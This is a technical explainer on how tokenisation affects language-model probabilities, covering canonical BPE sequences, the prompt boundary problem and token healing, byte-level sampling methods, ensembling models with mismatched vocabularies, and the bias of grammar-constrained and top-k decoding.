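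The results in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) imply that about 27% of the texts GPT-2 small generates are canonical from beginning to end, and about 38% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The other texts each contain at least one stretch that the tokeniser would have split differently. These deviations are rare at any single step. The GPT-2 texts had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and if they all reached that limit, 27% would correspond to about one deviation every 780 tokens.

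Restricting a model to canonical sequences is a hard constraint, which a program can enforce with either local or global normalisation. The table gives the log-loss on real text, in bits per string. Log-loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, so lower is better.

| Model and test text | Unrestricted | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Penn Treebank | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 |
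| Llama 3.1 8B, Penn Treebank | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WikiText | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

Neither version can make the log-loss worse, because both move probability from sequences that never occur in tokenised text to sequences that can. But the gain is only about 1% at best. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with the restriction built in gave a result within 0.3 bits per string of ordinary fine-tuning.

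The local version also beat the global one on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for five of the six models tested. Vieira and colleagues still regard the global version as correct in principle, because only it preserves the relative probabilities of canonical sequences. But preserving those probabilities is a different goal from predicting real text, and here the distortion from local normalisation happened to help prediction.

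Summing over all tokenisations made a much larger difference in Vieira and colleagues' work on converting tokens to characters. On the first 4,000 bytes of the WikiText test set, they measured 0.66 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 8B when they scored only the canonical token sequence, and 0.53 when they added the others. Three other models improved by similar proportions.

Much of that gain probably comes from WikiText's odd formatting, which puts spaces around punctuation and writes some hyphens as "@-@". In one passage about an actor, the canonical token sequence accounted for only 2.7% of the string's probability under GPT-2, and three other sequences were more likely. Models are less likely to depart from the canonical sequence in ordinary prose, so the improvement there is probably smaller.

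### The prompt boundary problem

Non-canonical sequences cause more visible trouble in prompts. A program normally tokenises the prompt separately, then has the model add tokens to the end. This forces a token boundary where the prompt ends, even if the tokeniser would not have put one there in the complete text.

If the user types a space after the earlier proverb's opening, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2's probability for "one" falls from 0.98 to 0.0000005. Choosing the most likely token at each step then continues the text with "ills of the world are seen". GPT-2's token " one" starts with a space, so the tokenized training text hardly ever has a separate space token followed by "one".

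Ending a prompt mid-word has the same effect. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a prompt that ended in "natural language processin". The model gave the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. The tokeniser had split the unfinished word into " process" and "in". In training text, " processing" is always a single token, so " process" followed by "in" is strong evidence that the word is something else.

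The same mismatch distorts the probability of a continuation. After "natural language", Llama 3.2 gives " processing" a probability of 0.788 and " processin" a probability of 0.0000135. Every text that continues with " processing" also continues with " processin", so the shorter string must be at least as likely as a prefix. The token-level probability of " processin" leaves out all the texts that continue with " processing".

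English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space, because tokenisers generally cut English text just before each space. This doesn't work where spaces don't separate the units people care about. In Chinese, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. In German, which joins words into long compounds, the figure ranged from 3% to 38%. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation fell inside a token for every tokeniser except Gemma's. A programmer who types "def main()" and waits for the model to add the colon may have stopped in the middle of the token "():".

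To measure the damage, the team asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the answer, which ended at a complete word but in the middle of a token. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when the prompt was cut back to the previous token boundary. Larger models did no better and were often worse. In one German example, Qwen3-32B was given "Stein" and had to complete "Steinstufen" (stone steps), but it wrote "Steinplatten" (stone slabs), although the correct word was in the instruction. When the prompt stopped at the token boundary, after "Ste", the model repeated the word correctly. Copying has only one right answer, which makes the effect easy to measure, but the team reached the same conclusion with translation and code completion.

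### Token healing

A common fix, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next generated token to begin with the removed text. For the proverb with the extra space, it removes the space and requires a token that starts with a space. The most likely such token is " one", so the model completes the proverb correctly.

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt, which is sometimes not enough. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" and requires the next token to begin with "l", but " wor" remains, so the model cannot choose the token " world". The most likely permitted token is "l" again, and the text continues as "Hello, worlwide".

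*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) describes a related gap in token healing. Suppose a tokeniser cuts "yummy" into "yum" and "my". Token healing removes "my" and can replace it with a longer token that starts the same way, such as "myu". It can't produce the sequence "yum", "m", "yum", which also begins with "yummy", because "m" is shorter than the text it removed. Removing more tokens reaches more sequences, but the program still needs a rule for how far to go back.

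### Why the cut matters when probabilities are rescaled

The effect of steering also depends on how text is split into tokens. Suppose that Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn are equally likely to speak next in a script, and that a user samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If each name is a single token, the names remain equally likely. If the tokeniser instead splits off the first letter, the first token is "A" with probability 0.2, "B" with 0.4 or "C" with 0.4. Squaring and rescaling changes these to 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. The second token splits each 0.44 equally between two names, so Alice ends up with 0.11 and each other name with 0.22.

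| Name | Original model | Squared, whole-name tokens | Squared, separate first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Bob, Blake, Charles, Cathryn | 20% each | 20% each | 22% each |

The name Alice loses almost half its probability because no other name starts with "A". Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ would remove it. The unedited model gives every name 20% under both tokenisers, so the difference comes entirely from rescaling. A product of two models that both have these probabilities would give the same result.

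Squaring the probabilities one character at a time still leaves Alice with 11%, because the first character is again "A", "B" or "C". Using characters does split the text the same way for every model, so the result no longer depends on the tokeniser. But only squaring the probabilities of complete names keeps all five at 20% however the names are split.

A small, informal experiment reproduced the effect with nanoGPT, a compact program for training models like GPT-2. The experimenter trained two models on web text, one with an ordinary tokeniser and the other with one that always split off a "c" at the start of a word. Each model wrote 1,000 passages of 200 characters. Words beginning with "c" were about equally common in both when the probabilities were unedited. Top-k sampling with $k = 200$ made them 3 percentage points more common in the second model than in the first. Adding a temperature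 of 0.8 increased the difference to 6 points, raising the share from about 4% to 10%.

The effect was more extreme in smaller models trained on Shakespeare. At a temperature of 0.1, 43% of the words began with "c", compared with 2% for the ordinary tokeniser. However, the experimenter gave only one comparison figure for each letter, and very low temperatures make any model's output repetitive, so these runs don't separate the effect of the cut from that of temperature as cleanly as the first experiment did.

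Readers objected that ordinary tokenisers give common words their own tokens, and that a trained model puts its probability on " cat" rather than on a separate "c". The experimenter agreed and limited the claim to words that a real tokeniser splits, such as rare words and some words beginning with "un-" or "non-". Readers also objected that top-k sampling and low temperature favor every likely token, short or long, so token length may matter little in practice.

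The experimenter also suggested that the effect might partly explain why language models overuse certain words. One reader thought later training to produce inoffensive answers was a more likely cause, and another said the useful test would be to look for the bias in existing models. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic holds in a trained network, but the size of the effect under a normal tokeniser is still unknown.

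### Summing over covering sequences

To continue a prompt correctly, a program needs to consider every token sequence whose text begins with that prompt, weighted by its probability. In principle, it could have the model generate complete texts from scratch and discard those that don't begin with the prompt, but it would discard almost all of them.

Vieira and colleagues get the same result from a finite set of sequences, which they call the covering of the prompt. A token sequence belongs to the covering if its text begins with the prompt and would fall short of it without the last token. Every longer sequence that begins with the prompt passes through exactly one member of the covering. If $\pi$ stands for prefix probability, the prefix probability of a string $\sigma$ is therefore

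$$\pi(\sigma) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{covering of } \sigma} \pi(y),$$

and the probability that the next character is $c$ is $\pi(\sigma c)/\pi(\sigma)$.

Here is how this works for "Hello, worl", with made-up figures and only three sequences in the covering:

| Ending of the covering sequence | Probability | Next character |
|---|---|---|
| " world" | 0.0300 | d |
| " worldwide" | 0.0010 | d |
| " wor", "l" | 0.0002 | not yet fixed |

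Suppose the model gives "d" a probability of only 0.05 after the third sequence, the one the tokeniser produces for the prompt. Ordinary generation uses only that sequence, so "d" gets 0.05. The covering gives (0.0300 + 0.0010 + 0.0002 × 0.05) / 0.0312, or about 0.99. The actual covering under GPT-2 has 36,608 members, and the sequence ending in " world" alone accounts for 98% of the probability.

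The size of the covering can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so Vieira and colleagues approximate it with a beam search, reading the prompt one character at a time:

1. If the last token of a sequence already extends to the next character, the program keeps the sequence when that character matches and drops it otherwise.
2. If a sequence ends just before the next character, the program extends it with every token that starts with that character.
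3. The program groups sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token, keeps the $K$ most probable groups and moves on.

The computation required grows in proportion to the length of the prompt times $K$. On one graphics processor, Llama 3.1 8B processed 36 bytes per second at $K = 2$, 27 at $K = 8$ and 6 at $K = 64$. The error in the next-byte probabilities hardly fell beyond $K = 8$, presumably because a few tokenisations hold most of the probability. Computing the exact probabilities was infeasible, so the team measured this error against its own method at $K = 128$. The results therefore show that the approximation stabilises as $K$ grows, but they don't directly measure how far it is from the exact probabilities.

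### Exact methods for canonical sequences

The covering is much smaller without non-canonical sequences. Phan and colleagues leave them out and use the example of a random process that generates the letters A and B. The vocabulary has the tokens "AA", "A" and "B", and the tokeniser always merges two neighbouring As. A model that learns the resulting token sequences perfectly predicts the next letter correctly after "AA", but it never generates an A straight after the token "A", even if the original process often does. The team calls this difference tokenisation bias, and it exists even though the token model and the original process give every complete string the same probability.

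The method finds the canonical covering by working backwards from the end of the prompt. For each possible starting point of the last token, it looks up the tokens that match the rest of the prompt. The tokens before it have to be canonical, so the ordinary tokeniser supplies them. The method then checks whether the full sequence is canonical and, if so, adds its probability to the total.

The method then generates text one byte at a time. Some covering sequences extend past the end of the prompt, and the program groups these by their next byte. To these groups it adds the sequences made of the prompt's own tokenisation followed by each possible next token. The total probability of each group is proportional to the probability of its byte, so the program rescales the totals, draws a byte and repeats. The number of model runs per byte doesn't grow with the length of the text, but a token usually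 contains several bytes, so generation takes more steps than it would token by token. The implementation also needs a lot of memory.

Phan and colleagues tested the byte-level method on filling gaps in Python programs with CodeLlama 7B. In one prompt format, the model continues directly from the code before the gap, which may end mid-token. Here the byte-level method raised the share of solved problems by about 18 percentage points over ordinary generation, but by only about one point over token healing. A second format avoids the boundary problem by putting a special marker between the existing code and the new code. Ordinary generation in that format did nearly as well as the byte-level method when each model had ten attempts.

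On general benchmarks, where prompts rarely end mid-token, byte-level and token-level generation usually scored about the same. Llama 2 7B was one exception, falling from 15.1% to 12.5% on arithmetic word problems. Even with exact probabilities, the two methods can give different answers when a program always picks the most likely option. For example, if the whole-name tokens Alice, Bob and Blake have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the most likely token is Alice, but the most likely first byte is "B".

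ByteSampler, the method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, finds the canonical covering with less computation. It arranges the token sequences in a tree, extends each branch with tokens that agree with the prompt, and removes a branch when two neighbouring tokens form a pair that the tokeniser would never produce. Checking pairs is enough under byte-pair encoding, because a sequence is canonical exactly when all its neighbouring pairs are. Only one canonical tokenisation is possible except near the end of the prompt, so the tree has a long trunk with a few short branches at the end. As new bytes arrive, the program updates the branches without rebuilding the trunk.

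For random 100-character extracts of training text, ordinary tokenisation needed an average of 23.5 tokens of computation. ByteSampler needed 0.7 more. Phan and colleagues' method needed 49.5 more, or 2.1 with caching, and the complete covering would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰. ByteSampler generated text byte by byte 2.7 times faster than Phan and colleagues' method. It generated text as fast as the beam method at $K = 1$ and processed prompts 8.6 times faster.

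The next table compares accuracy in predicting the next character when text is cut at a random point. The English test used OLMo 2 1B and the Chinese test used Qwen3 1.7B.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenisation | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Token healing (back one token) | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Back two tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| Back four tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

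Going back four tokens did slightly worse than going back two, probably because the model often rebuilds the removed text from unusual tokens. Token healing recovers most of the loss, but a 10-point loss remains in English, which is a good reason to prefer an exact method when its overhead is below one token per prompt. The random cuts make the problem look more common than it is for most users, since about 80% of the English extracts in the overhead test ended mid-word.

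ByteSampler also preserves prediction quality. On English text it needed 0.87 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for the original token model and 6.94 for character predictions without correction. A user who only wants to repair the prompt can draw one branch from the tree and then generate ordinary tokens, which adds almost no overhead. Generating every byte separately is slower, since an English token covers about 4.5 characters, and is mainly useful for operations that must happen at each byte, such as combining models with different vocabularies.

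Both methods are exact only if we ignore the probability the model assigns to non-canonical sequences. The beam method includes those sequences but drops unlikely groups. For ordinary prompts, all three methods should give similar results, since most of the probability usually lies on canonical sequences. The choice of method could matter more for text like WikiText's, where the most likely sequence is often non-canonical.

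### How well models read unusual tokenisations

One reply to the third view is that models handle unusual token splits better than the boundary problem suggests. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer requests, on 20 benchmarks. They left the input text unchanged but split it into tokens either at random or character by character. The table shows the average share of normal performance that each model kept.

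| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models with higher scores under normal tokenisation also lost less performance when the prompt was tokenised non-canonically. So non-canonical tokenisation doesn't prevent a capable model from interpreting the words in a prompt. The models generally answered in canonical tokens.

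Base models, which have no instruction tuning, behaved very differently. When Zheng and colleagues gave one a request split into single characters, its answer began "I aam glade tio hear". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat a word from its separate characters 91% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling a real misspelling from a correctly spelled word split in an unusual way. Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models mistake unusual tokens for spelling errors and imitate them. Instruction-tuned models also confuse the two, but they have learned to answer fluently however the request looks.

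This robustness depends on a clear break between the request and the answer. When the team fine-tuned a model on requests and answers without special markers between them, its output was still incoherent after single-character input. The prompt boundary problem arises without this break because the model has to finish a word or expression that the user started. It will therefore be rare in chats with an assistant, but may be common in code completion or when the user supplies the first words of an answer.

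Unusual tokenisations can even help. Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting code into single characters raised accuracy in choosing the right description of a program from 68.6% to 82.9%. The text itself did not change, so a model's probabilities can depend heavily on tokenisation that the user never sees.

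## Combining models that have different vocabularies

Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, so their next-token scores apply to different sets of tokens. For example, if a reply begins with "No", Model A might continue it with the single token " thanks", while Model B would need two tokens, " thank" and "s", for the same word.

| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
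| No thanks | " thanks": 0.60 | " thank", "s": 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| No thank you | " thank", " you": 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | " thank", " you": 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| No way | " way": 0.30 | " way": 0.30 |

The two models give the replies almost the same probabilities, but their next-token distributions look very different. A's 0.6 for " thanks" is the probability of one word, while B's 0.7 for " thank" also covers "No thank you", so adding the two logits would combine the scores of different events. Matching only the tokens that both models have doesn't help, because A uses the shared token " thank" only for "No thank you" and gives it 0.1.

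### Scoring one model's text with another

Different vocabularies cause no difficulty when the text is already finished. To score A's reply "No thanks" with B, a program splits it with B's tokeniser and multiplies the probabilities B gives the tokens, 0.7 and 0.9. The result, 0.63, can be compared with A's 0.60, and B needs only one run to score all the tokens.

During generation, the program needs a score from B for every token that A might write next. If B splits some of these tokens into pieces, it has to run again after each distinct first piece, and there may be thousands of them. If B's tokens are longer than A's, the program has to add up the probabilities of several of them. In the other direction, A's probability that the text continues with the letters " thank" is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, although A gives the token " thank" itself only 0.1. In longer texts, one model's tokens can also cross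 the other's token boundaries, and the exact score is then a sum over covering sequences, as in the conversion to characters. Most methods for combining such models use an approximation that takes less computation.

### Matching tokens by spelling

The simplest approach is to merge the vocabularies. Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, call their version GaC:

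1. The program builds one list of all the tokens that any of the models has.
2. Each model computes its next-token distribution, with zero for tokens outside its own vocabulary.
3. The program averages the distributions and draws a token.
4. Each model's tokeniser converts the drawn token into its own tokens and adds them to that model's copy of the text.

If the program draws " thanks", B's copy therefore receives " thank" and "s". Yu and colleagues argue that such conflicts are rare enough to ignore. They tokenised 5,000 common English words with several models' tokenisers, and every pair of tokenisers split more than 90% of the words identically. This supports their argument for plain English, but the test didn't include numbers, code or other languages.

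GaC worked well when the models were about equally good. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B each averaged 68.3% across five benchmarks, and together they reached 71.1%. Combining Llama 3 with the weaker Qwen1.5 72B gave 68.0%, slightly worse than Llama 3 alone.

Yu and colleagues also tried generating text with a small model and using a second model only when the small one gave its top token a probability of 0.5 or less, which happened at 7.7% of tokens. This raised the average score from 55.6% to 58.0% and the time per token from 28 to 31 milliseconds. Using both models at every token gave a score of 59.7% but took 51 milliseconds per token. For long-form text, however, Yun, Ki and colleagues found in *When to Ensemble* that combining models at every token often makes the output worse.

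In *Determine-Then-Ensemble*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2024) combine scores only over the union of each model's $k$ most likely tokens, so their method, UniTE, never has to align two complete vocabularies. They also recommend choosing compatible models first, because differences in ability, vocabulary size and response style affect the result. In *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies*, Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues (2025) instead require the models' tokens to agree in the characters they spell. In machine translation, this often did better than either model alone.

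### Matching tokens by meaning

Every model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. Two methods use these similarities to translate one model's distribution into another's vocabulary.

*Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* (Xu, Lu and Zhang, 2024) presents EVA, a method that starts from the tokens two models share. EVA learns a transformation that maps one model's embeddings of the shared tokens close to the other's. It then measures how similar every token of the first model is to every token of the second, keeps at most ten matches per token, and discards weak or uninformative ones. The remaining matches form a table that converts the first model's probabilities into scores for the second model's tokens. At each step, EVA averages the converted distributions, using only models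 whose top token is among the few most likely tokens of at least one other model.

EVA solved 42.9% of arithmetic word problems by combining four models of about 7 billion parameters each, compared with 32.3% for the best single model. A method that only picked the best of the models' finished answers reached 39.6%, which means much of the gain did not require combining token scores.

*Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeePEn, which needs no learned transformation. DeePEn describes each token by how similar its embedding is to those of the shared tokens, which serve as anchors. A model's next-token distribution then becomes a weighted average of these descriptions, in a form common to all the models. DeePEn averages the results across models and converts the average back into a distribution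 over one main model's tokens. To do this, it starts from the main model's own distribution and adjusts it in five small steps to bring its description closer to the average.

Huang and colleagues compared DeePEn with a method that matches tokens by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. With two models, DeePEn raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 53.9% to 55.4%, while edit-distance matching lowered it to 18.5%, partly because it produced incomplete words. With four models, both methods scored about 56%, and a majority vote over the final answers scored 63.2%.

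Matching by meaning also means that the method no longer combines the probabilities that the models give to the same text. EVA's similarity table links "use" with "uses" (0.40) and "utilize" (0.32), so some of the probability that one model gives to "use" can end up on a different word. This may be harmless or even useful when only the answer to a question matters.

### Converting every model to bytes

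A string has only one spelling in bytes. Once each model gives next-byte probabilities, their scores refer to the same events, so a program can combine them in any way. For each benchmark, Phan and colleagues tested this by averaging the next-byte probabilities of the best two of three models. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Best model | Second model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
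| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.4 | 62.1 | 65.4 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 80.3 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ) | 28.8 | 23.4 | 30.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 63.5 | 58.1 | 64.2 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 61.5 | 39.0 | 55.8 |
| Python, HumanEval | 36.5 | 33.5 | 42.1 |
| Python, MBPP | 53.6 | 47.4 | 53.6 |

Most of the gains are small. In the arithmetic result, as in GaC's, equal weights give a much weaker model too much influence. The method also takes considerable computation, because each model has to run for every byte.

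### Reducing every model to a shared vocabulary

Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, generalise byte-level conversion. Their method converts a model to use only part of its vocabulary without changing the probability it gives any string. If two models can both be reduced to their shared tokens, the program can combine them in steps longer than a byte.

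In the example, the shared tokens are " thank", "s", " you" and " way", so only A has to change. The method splits A's " thanks" into " thank" and "s". The probability of " thank" becomes 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, because both " thanks" and " thank you" now begin with it. After " thank", the probability of "s" is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and that of " you" is 0.14. "No thanks" still has a probability of 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.60.

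For a real model, the program works like the next-byte method of Phan and colleagues, but it groups the possible token sequences by their next shared piece instead of their next byte. To save time, it considers only the model's most likely next tokens at each step (300 in the experiments).

Like the next-byte method, this method leaves out non-canonical tokenisations, and it also cuts off at 300 tokens, but these approximations seem to lose very little. Chijiwa and colleagues restricted Qwen2.5-3B, a model from Alibaba, to tokens of at most four bytes. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems was 71.4%, compared with 71.3% for the original. When they instead set the probabilities of the longer tokens to zero and rescaled the rest, without reassigning the longer tokens' probabilities to their shorter pieces, accuracy fell to 23.7%.

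Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 151,665 tokens and Falcon3's has 131,072. The two share 63,552 tokens. Combining Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B over this shared vocabulary generated text at 33.5 bytes per second, about twice the 17.0 from combining them byte by byte.

Bytes still have one advantage, because a string can be split into bytes in only one way. The reduction splits text with each model's own tokeniser before it breaks the tokens into shared pieces, so the two reduced models can still split the same string differently. For example, if one tokeniser splits "abc" into "ab" and "c" while the other splits it into "a" and "bc", and all four tokens are shared, the reduction leaves both splits unchanged.

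### Why products fail when spellings differ

GaC, EVA, DeePEn and the byte ensembles of Phan and colleagues all average probabilities, whereas steering formulas such as DExperts multiply them. Chijiwa and colleagues tested both operations on Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B. The union method in the table gives each model a zero for any token it lacks. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Planning (ACPBench) | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) |
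|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 71.3 | 27.9 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Falcon3-7B alone | 76.7 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| Union, average | 80.7 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 42.7 |
| Union, product | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 1.9 |
| Bytes, average | 82.0 | 30.4 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| Bytes, product | 82.5 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Shared vocabulary, average | 81.9 | 31.6 | 36.7 | 42.6 |
| Shared vocabulary, product | 81.1 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 42.0 |

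Union matching mostly worked for averages, but it lost about 11 points on the planning questions. For products, arithmetic accuracy fell from 80.7% to 27.6%. Accuracy on exam questions was 1.9%, far below random guessing, which suggests that the output was often too garbled to contain a valid answer. Bytes and the shared vocabulary worked about equally well with either operation.

Chijiwa and colleagues suggest that union matching may fail because it ignores partial matches between tokens. The "No" example shows how this would especially hurt a product. The last column multiplies the models' probabilities for complete replies and rescales once.

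| Reply | Union, average | Union, product | Shared vocabulary, product | Product of complete strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thanks | 0.48 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| No thank you | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| No way | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

B has no token " thanks", so it gives that token a probability of zero, and multiplying by zero rules the token out however likely it is under A. The program can still choose " thank", which both models have. But A has a single token for the whole word, so it gives "s" a probability of zero after " thank", and this spelling is ruled out too. Multiplying therefore eliminates "No thanks", even though it is the most likely reply under both models. Averaging keeps half of each model's probability, so "No thanks" remains the most likely reply. Subtraction would be worse than multiplying, because it divides by the zero.

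A small vocabulary mismatch can be enough to make a combination fail. The union product of Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo2-1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, solved 2.6% of the arithmetic problems, while each model alone solved about 34%. All but 1,116 of OLMo's 100,278 tokens are also in Qwen's vocabulary. A plausible explanation is the way the models split numbers. Qwen's tokeniser splits them into single digits, whereas OLMo's keeps up to three digits together, and the 1,100 possible strings of two or three digits could account for most of the missing tokens. If the next number is likely to be 16 under both models, OLMo gives a high score to the token "16" and Qwen gives one to "1". The product removes "16", and after a separate "1", OLMo is likely to end the number. On planning and exam questions, the same pair's union product scored within about a point of the shared-vocabulary product.

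The benefit of combining these models is less clear than the damage from mismatched spellings. No combination of Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B beat the better single model on planning or exam questions. In arithmetic, choosing the most likely byte instead of the most likely token raised Falcon3's own score from 76.7% to 78.9%, so the byte-level product's gain over Falcon3 was 3.6 points rather than 5.8. Another pair, OLMo2-13B and Falcon3-7B, scored 69.4% over their shared vocabulary, lower than either model alone.

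Using a common vocabulary also doesn't remove local normalisation, which rescales the combined scores at each token. This is why the shared-vocabulary product in the example gives "No thanks" a probability of 0.83, while the product of complete strings gives it 0.80.

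## How far token-level scoring can depart from string-level scoring

Token-level and string-level combination assign a string probabilities that differ by the factor $\prod_t Z_t / Z$. The two distributions are therefore identical when the product of the step constants $Z_t$ is the same for every allowed string.

Gareev and colleagues point out that top-k sampling meets this condition when $k$ covers the whole vocabulary, which leaves the model unedited, and when $k$ is 1, which leaves only one possible string. A less trivial case is a model that writes exactly ten random digits, combined with a program that forbids the digit 7. Forbidding 7 removes a tenth of the probability at every step, whatever came before, so the constants always multiply to $0.9^{10}$. If the model could stop after any digit, short strings would involve fewer of these steps than long ones, and the two methods would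 disagree.

### What a grammar mask does

Hard constraints show the gap most clearly, because the string-level target is easy to state. Suppose a user needs a valid database query. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and a program can enforce it during generation. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an incremental parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The program sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest and draws a token. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) defines this masking as removing every token that provably leads outside the grammar.

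A mask acts as a second model that scores each token 1 or 0, so the step constant $Z_t$ is the total probability the language model gives to the allowed tokens. The string-level target is the language model's distribution over complete strings, restricted to the valid ones and rescaled once.

A slow but exact way to sample from that target is to let the model write freely and start over whenever it breaks a rule. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that masking goes back only to the position just before the error. All the text before that position stays, including the choices that made the error likely.

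### The 17-string example

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case adapted from a 2024 paper on grammar-aligned decoding by Kanghee Park and colleagues. A model writes five binary digits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. Since the model makes all 32 strings equally likely, each of the 17 valid ones should appear 1/17 of the time, or about 6%.

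| String | Model | Step constants | Token-level mask | Whole-string target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1, ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each string that begins with 1 | 1/32 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the other 15 | 1/32 | | 0 | 0 |

At the first digit, both 0 and 1 have valid completions, so the mask leaves each with a probability of one half. After a 0, the model would write another 0 only half the time, but the mask removes the 1 and rescaling raises the probability of 0 to one. This happens at each of the four remaining digits, so the program writes 00000 half the time.

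The mask depends only on whether a prefix has a valid completion, not on how likely the model is to write one. The chance of a valid completion is 1/16 if the first digit is 0 and 100% if it is 1. Multiplying the first-digit probabilities, 1/2 each, by these chances gives 1/32 and 16/32, which rescale to the correct 1/17 and 16/17. Masking needs no correction after the first digit.

Token order alone can create a gap. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example with three binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. Masking produces 100 half the time, and 010 and 001 a quarter of the time each, although the strings differ only in the position of the 1.

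Counting the valid completions is enough in these examples because the model is uniform, but in general their probabilities matter too. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives an example in which the only valid strings are *a* and *ba*. The model begins with *a* 60% of the time and then stops, as it should, 10% of the time. It begins with *b* 40% of the time and then writes the required *a* only 1% of the time. Masking produces *ba* 40% of the time, although *ba* has only about 6% of the probability the model gives to valid strings.

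Alpay and Senturk also prove that masking gives the correct next-token distribution exactly when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid string. When the chances differ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the masked distribution from the correct one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest chance to the smallest.

### Growth with length

The error in the 17-string example grows as the strings get longer. With 20 digits instead of five, masking would still produce the all-zero string half the time, but that string's correct share would be 1 in 524,289.

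Gareev and colleagues proved that the same can happen with top-k sampling and top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen share $p$ of the probability. For some models with a maximum length of $T$ tokens, the divergence between the locally and globally normalised versions grows at least in proportion to $T$.

The proof constructs such a model, which either writes a single token and stops or begins a long text in which each later token is drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Top-k sampling removes nothing from the short reply, but it cuts the long texts' total probability at each later token. Suppose the two openings are equally likely and top-k keeps half the vocabulary. Local normalisation then produces a long text 50% of the time. With ten random tokens after the opening, global normalisation does so about 0.1% of the time, because the long texts' total probability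 has been halved ten times.

In a second construction, the divergence from the global version to the local one grows instead. The model repeats one token with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches permanently to random text. Over 100 tokens, with half the vocabulary kept, local sampling almost always switches, while global sampling repeats the token to the end 80% of the time.

These results show only that such models exist, and long stretches of uniformly random tokens are nothing like ordinary language. Gareev and colleagues also prove an upper limit for every model with a maximum length:

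$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; T\,\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}}$$

The limit holds in both directions. The smallest share of the probability that the method is guaranteed to keep at any step is $p_{\min}$, which is $p$ for top-p sampling and $k$ divided by the vocabulary size for top-k. Each step constant lies between $p_{\min}$ and 1, so their product over $T$ steps is at least $p_{\min}^{\,T}$.

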